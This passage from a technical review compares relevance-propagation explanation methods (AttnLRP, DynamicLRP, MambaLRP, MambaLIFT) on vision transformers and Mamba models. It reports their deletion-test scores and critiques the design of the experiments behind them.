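Achtibat and colleagues tested ViT-B-16 on ImageNet by replacing parts of each image with a baseline value and measuring the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. CP-LRP, the earlier method by Ali and colleagues, does not propagate relevance through the softmax. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the network on many altered images.

| Method | Area between curves |
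|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
| Random | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-epsilon | 2.53 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-gamma | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with LRP-gamma | 6.19 |

AttnLRP did best, but its new softmax rule contributed little. Switching from LRP-epsilon to LRP-gamma in the ordinary linear layers raised CP-LRP's result by 3.53, while replacing CP-LRP with AttnLRP added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the effect of LRP-gamma to the noisy gradients of vision transformers, and say that adjusting $\gamma$ remains crucial for accurate heatmaps.

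Binder and colleagues note that LRP-gamma has produced highly faithful explanations for transformers and Mamba models, but that the reasons for LRP's success are still poorly understood. AttnLRP's derivation doesn't explain this success, because it uses deep Taylor decomposition and so is also open to Sixt and Landgraf's objection that suitable root points can justify almost any heatmap.

### Rules for basic operations

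Software for AttnLRP needs a specially adapted version of each model. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this with DynamicLRP, which defines relevance rules for basic operations on tensors (arrays of numbers), such as addition, multiplication and reshaping. Deep-learning software already records a network as a graph of these operations to compute gradients. DynamicLRP's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in the graphs of 15 models.

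The graph doesn't always store the numbers that LRP needs. The gradient of $a + b$ is 1 for both inputs, so the software doesn't need to keep $a$ and $b$ to compute it, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues back through the graph until it finds a stored value. It recomputes the missing numbers from that value and completes the division. The "promise" in the paper's title is the placeholder for the unfinished calculation.

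The rule that Lee and Millan Arias suggest for addition is a problem for the positive-evidence interpretation:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\, R_{a+b} .$$

Bach and colleagues rejected this division by absolute size because it can give positive relevance to a number that lowered the sum. Additions occur throughout a transformer because each block adds its output to its input.

Two of the faithfulness experiments used images, and both replaced pixels with a blurred version of the image. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, far above Integrated Gradients (0.10) and random order (−0.02). The tie mainly checks the implementation, since Lee and Millan Arias set up DynamicLRP to imitate AttnLRP and skipped the softmax. They also ranked each patch by its highest pixel relevance, so a patch with one very red pixel would be replaced early even if the rest of it were blue.

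On VGG16, a convolutional network, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, Zennit's LRP 1.69 and SmoothGrad 1.50. DynamicLRP's lead came entirely from the test that removed the least relevant pixels first. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, SmoothGrad caused the largest fall (2.87), followed by Zennit (2.72) and DynamicLRP (2.65). The text and the table captions are inconsistent about which image dataset was used with which network. For Mamba, Lee and Millan Arias checked only that their rules covered the operations of a language model, and did not test any heatmaps.

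### MambaLRP and MambaLIFT

On Vim-S, MambaLRP scored 4.715, well ahead of the best attention-based method (2.676), a simpler version of LRP (2.548) and gradient times input (−0.018). Removing the rule that treats the selection parameters as constants lowered the score to 0.144. Removing the halving rule alone lowered it to 4.022, and removing the rule for the activation function alone lowered it to 4.618.

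Kakati and Puhan compared MambaLIFT with MambaLRP on VMamba-T and the larger VMamba-B. MambaLRP divides the class score, whereas MambaLIFT divides the difference between the image's score and a reference's score. MambaLIFT's main version averages the heatmaps from four random-noise references. The study is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, but its design is unusually careful. The authors used 1,000 ImageNet images to choose the settings for VMamba-T, fixed them for both models, and ran the final comparison on 1,000 other images. They also named mean colour as the main fill in advance, with blur as a check.

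With the mean-colour fill, MambaLIFT scored 4.160 on VMamba-T and MambaLRP 3.876. On VMamba-B the scores were 3.810 and 3.716. Integrated Gradients with the same noise references reached 2.539 and 2.684. The intervals for MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP were:

| Fill | Model | 95% interval for the lead | Verdict under the preset criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | VMamba-T | 0.223 to 0.347 | Superior |
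| Mean colour | VMamba-B | 0.032 to 0.158 | Superior |
| Blur | VMamba-T | 0.003 to 0.118 | Non-inferior |
| Blur | VMamba-B | −0.029 to 0.087 | Equivalent |

"Non-inferior" means that the whole interval lies above −0.10, and "equivalent" means that the 90% interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. MambaLIFT was therefore clearly better with one fill and about as good with the other.

Averaging several heatmaps may explain much of MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP, which had no comparable averaging. On the first 1,000 images, MambaLIFT reached at most 3.83 with mean colour as its only reference, slightly below MambaLRP's best of 3.85. It reached 4.10 only with the four noise references. MambaLIFT also took 8.7 seconds per image on VMamba-T when it processed the references one after another, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP.

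Kakati and Puhan ranked pixels by absolute relevance, so MambaLIFT's result of 4.160 doesn't show whether red pixels raised the class score or blue pixels lowered it. It also doesn't show whether red pixels favoured the class over a rival, because the curves track only one class score.

Another of Kakati and Puhan's experiments does bear on the sign of relevance, though for parts of the network instead of pixels. MambaLIFT can calculate how much relevance passes through the state's memory. In 250 images with noise references, the memory's share averaged 30% of the difference in class score between image and reference. If this share measured the effect of removing the memory's contribution, the class score should have fallen when they stopped the memory from carrying information about the image forward. Instead, it rose by an average of 29% of the difference. They conclude that conserved relevance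 need not predict the effects of interventions.

### Findings repeated on the newer architectures

The deletion results have carried over best to these architectures. On ViT-B-16, Vim-S and both versions of VMamba, specialised LRP rules ranked image regions far better than random order, and gradient times input did poorly, as it had with large regions on ResNet-50. The benefit of LRP-gamma varies more between models. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.25 instead of 0 raised MambaLRP's result on VMamba-T from 1.89 to 3.85 but made almost no difference on Vim-S (4.715 against 4.684).

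The VMamba experiments also confirmed that conservation doesn't determine the heatmap. Kakati and Puhan tried other ways of splitting the three-factor product through which an input enters the state. All the complete splits conserved the total, but splitting the product one factor at a time gave heatmaps whose rank correlation with the original was 0.83 or 0.85. Changing the reference had a larger effect. Black and mean-colour references gave almost the same score difference to explain, 8.93 and 8.94, but the rank correlation between their heatmaps was 0.11.

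The main experiments on these architectures did not compare heatmaps for two different classes, the test that exposed the z-plus rule's weakness on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. That test is needed because LRP-gamma, which accounts for most of the improvement on ViT-B-16, moves closer to the z-plus rule as $\gamma$ grows. Randomising the weights and using grids of four photographs would also help test the new rules.

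Tests of individual regions are also missing. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write that a Chinese watermark influenced one prediction, but their evidence is just the MambaLRP heatmap that highlights it. They could test the claim by editing the watermark out of that photograph and pasting it into others, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag.
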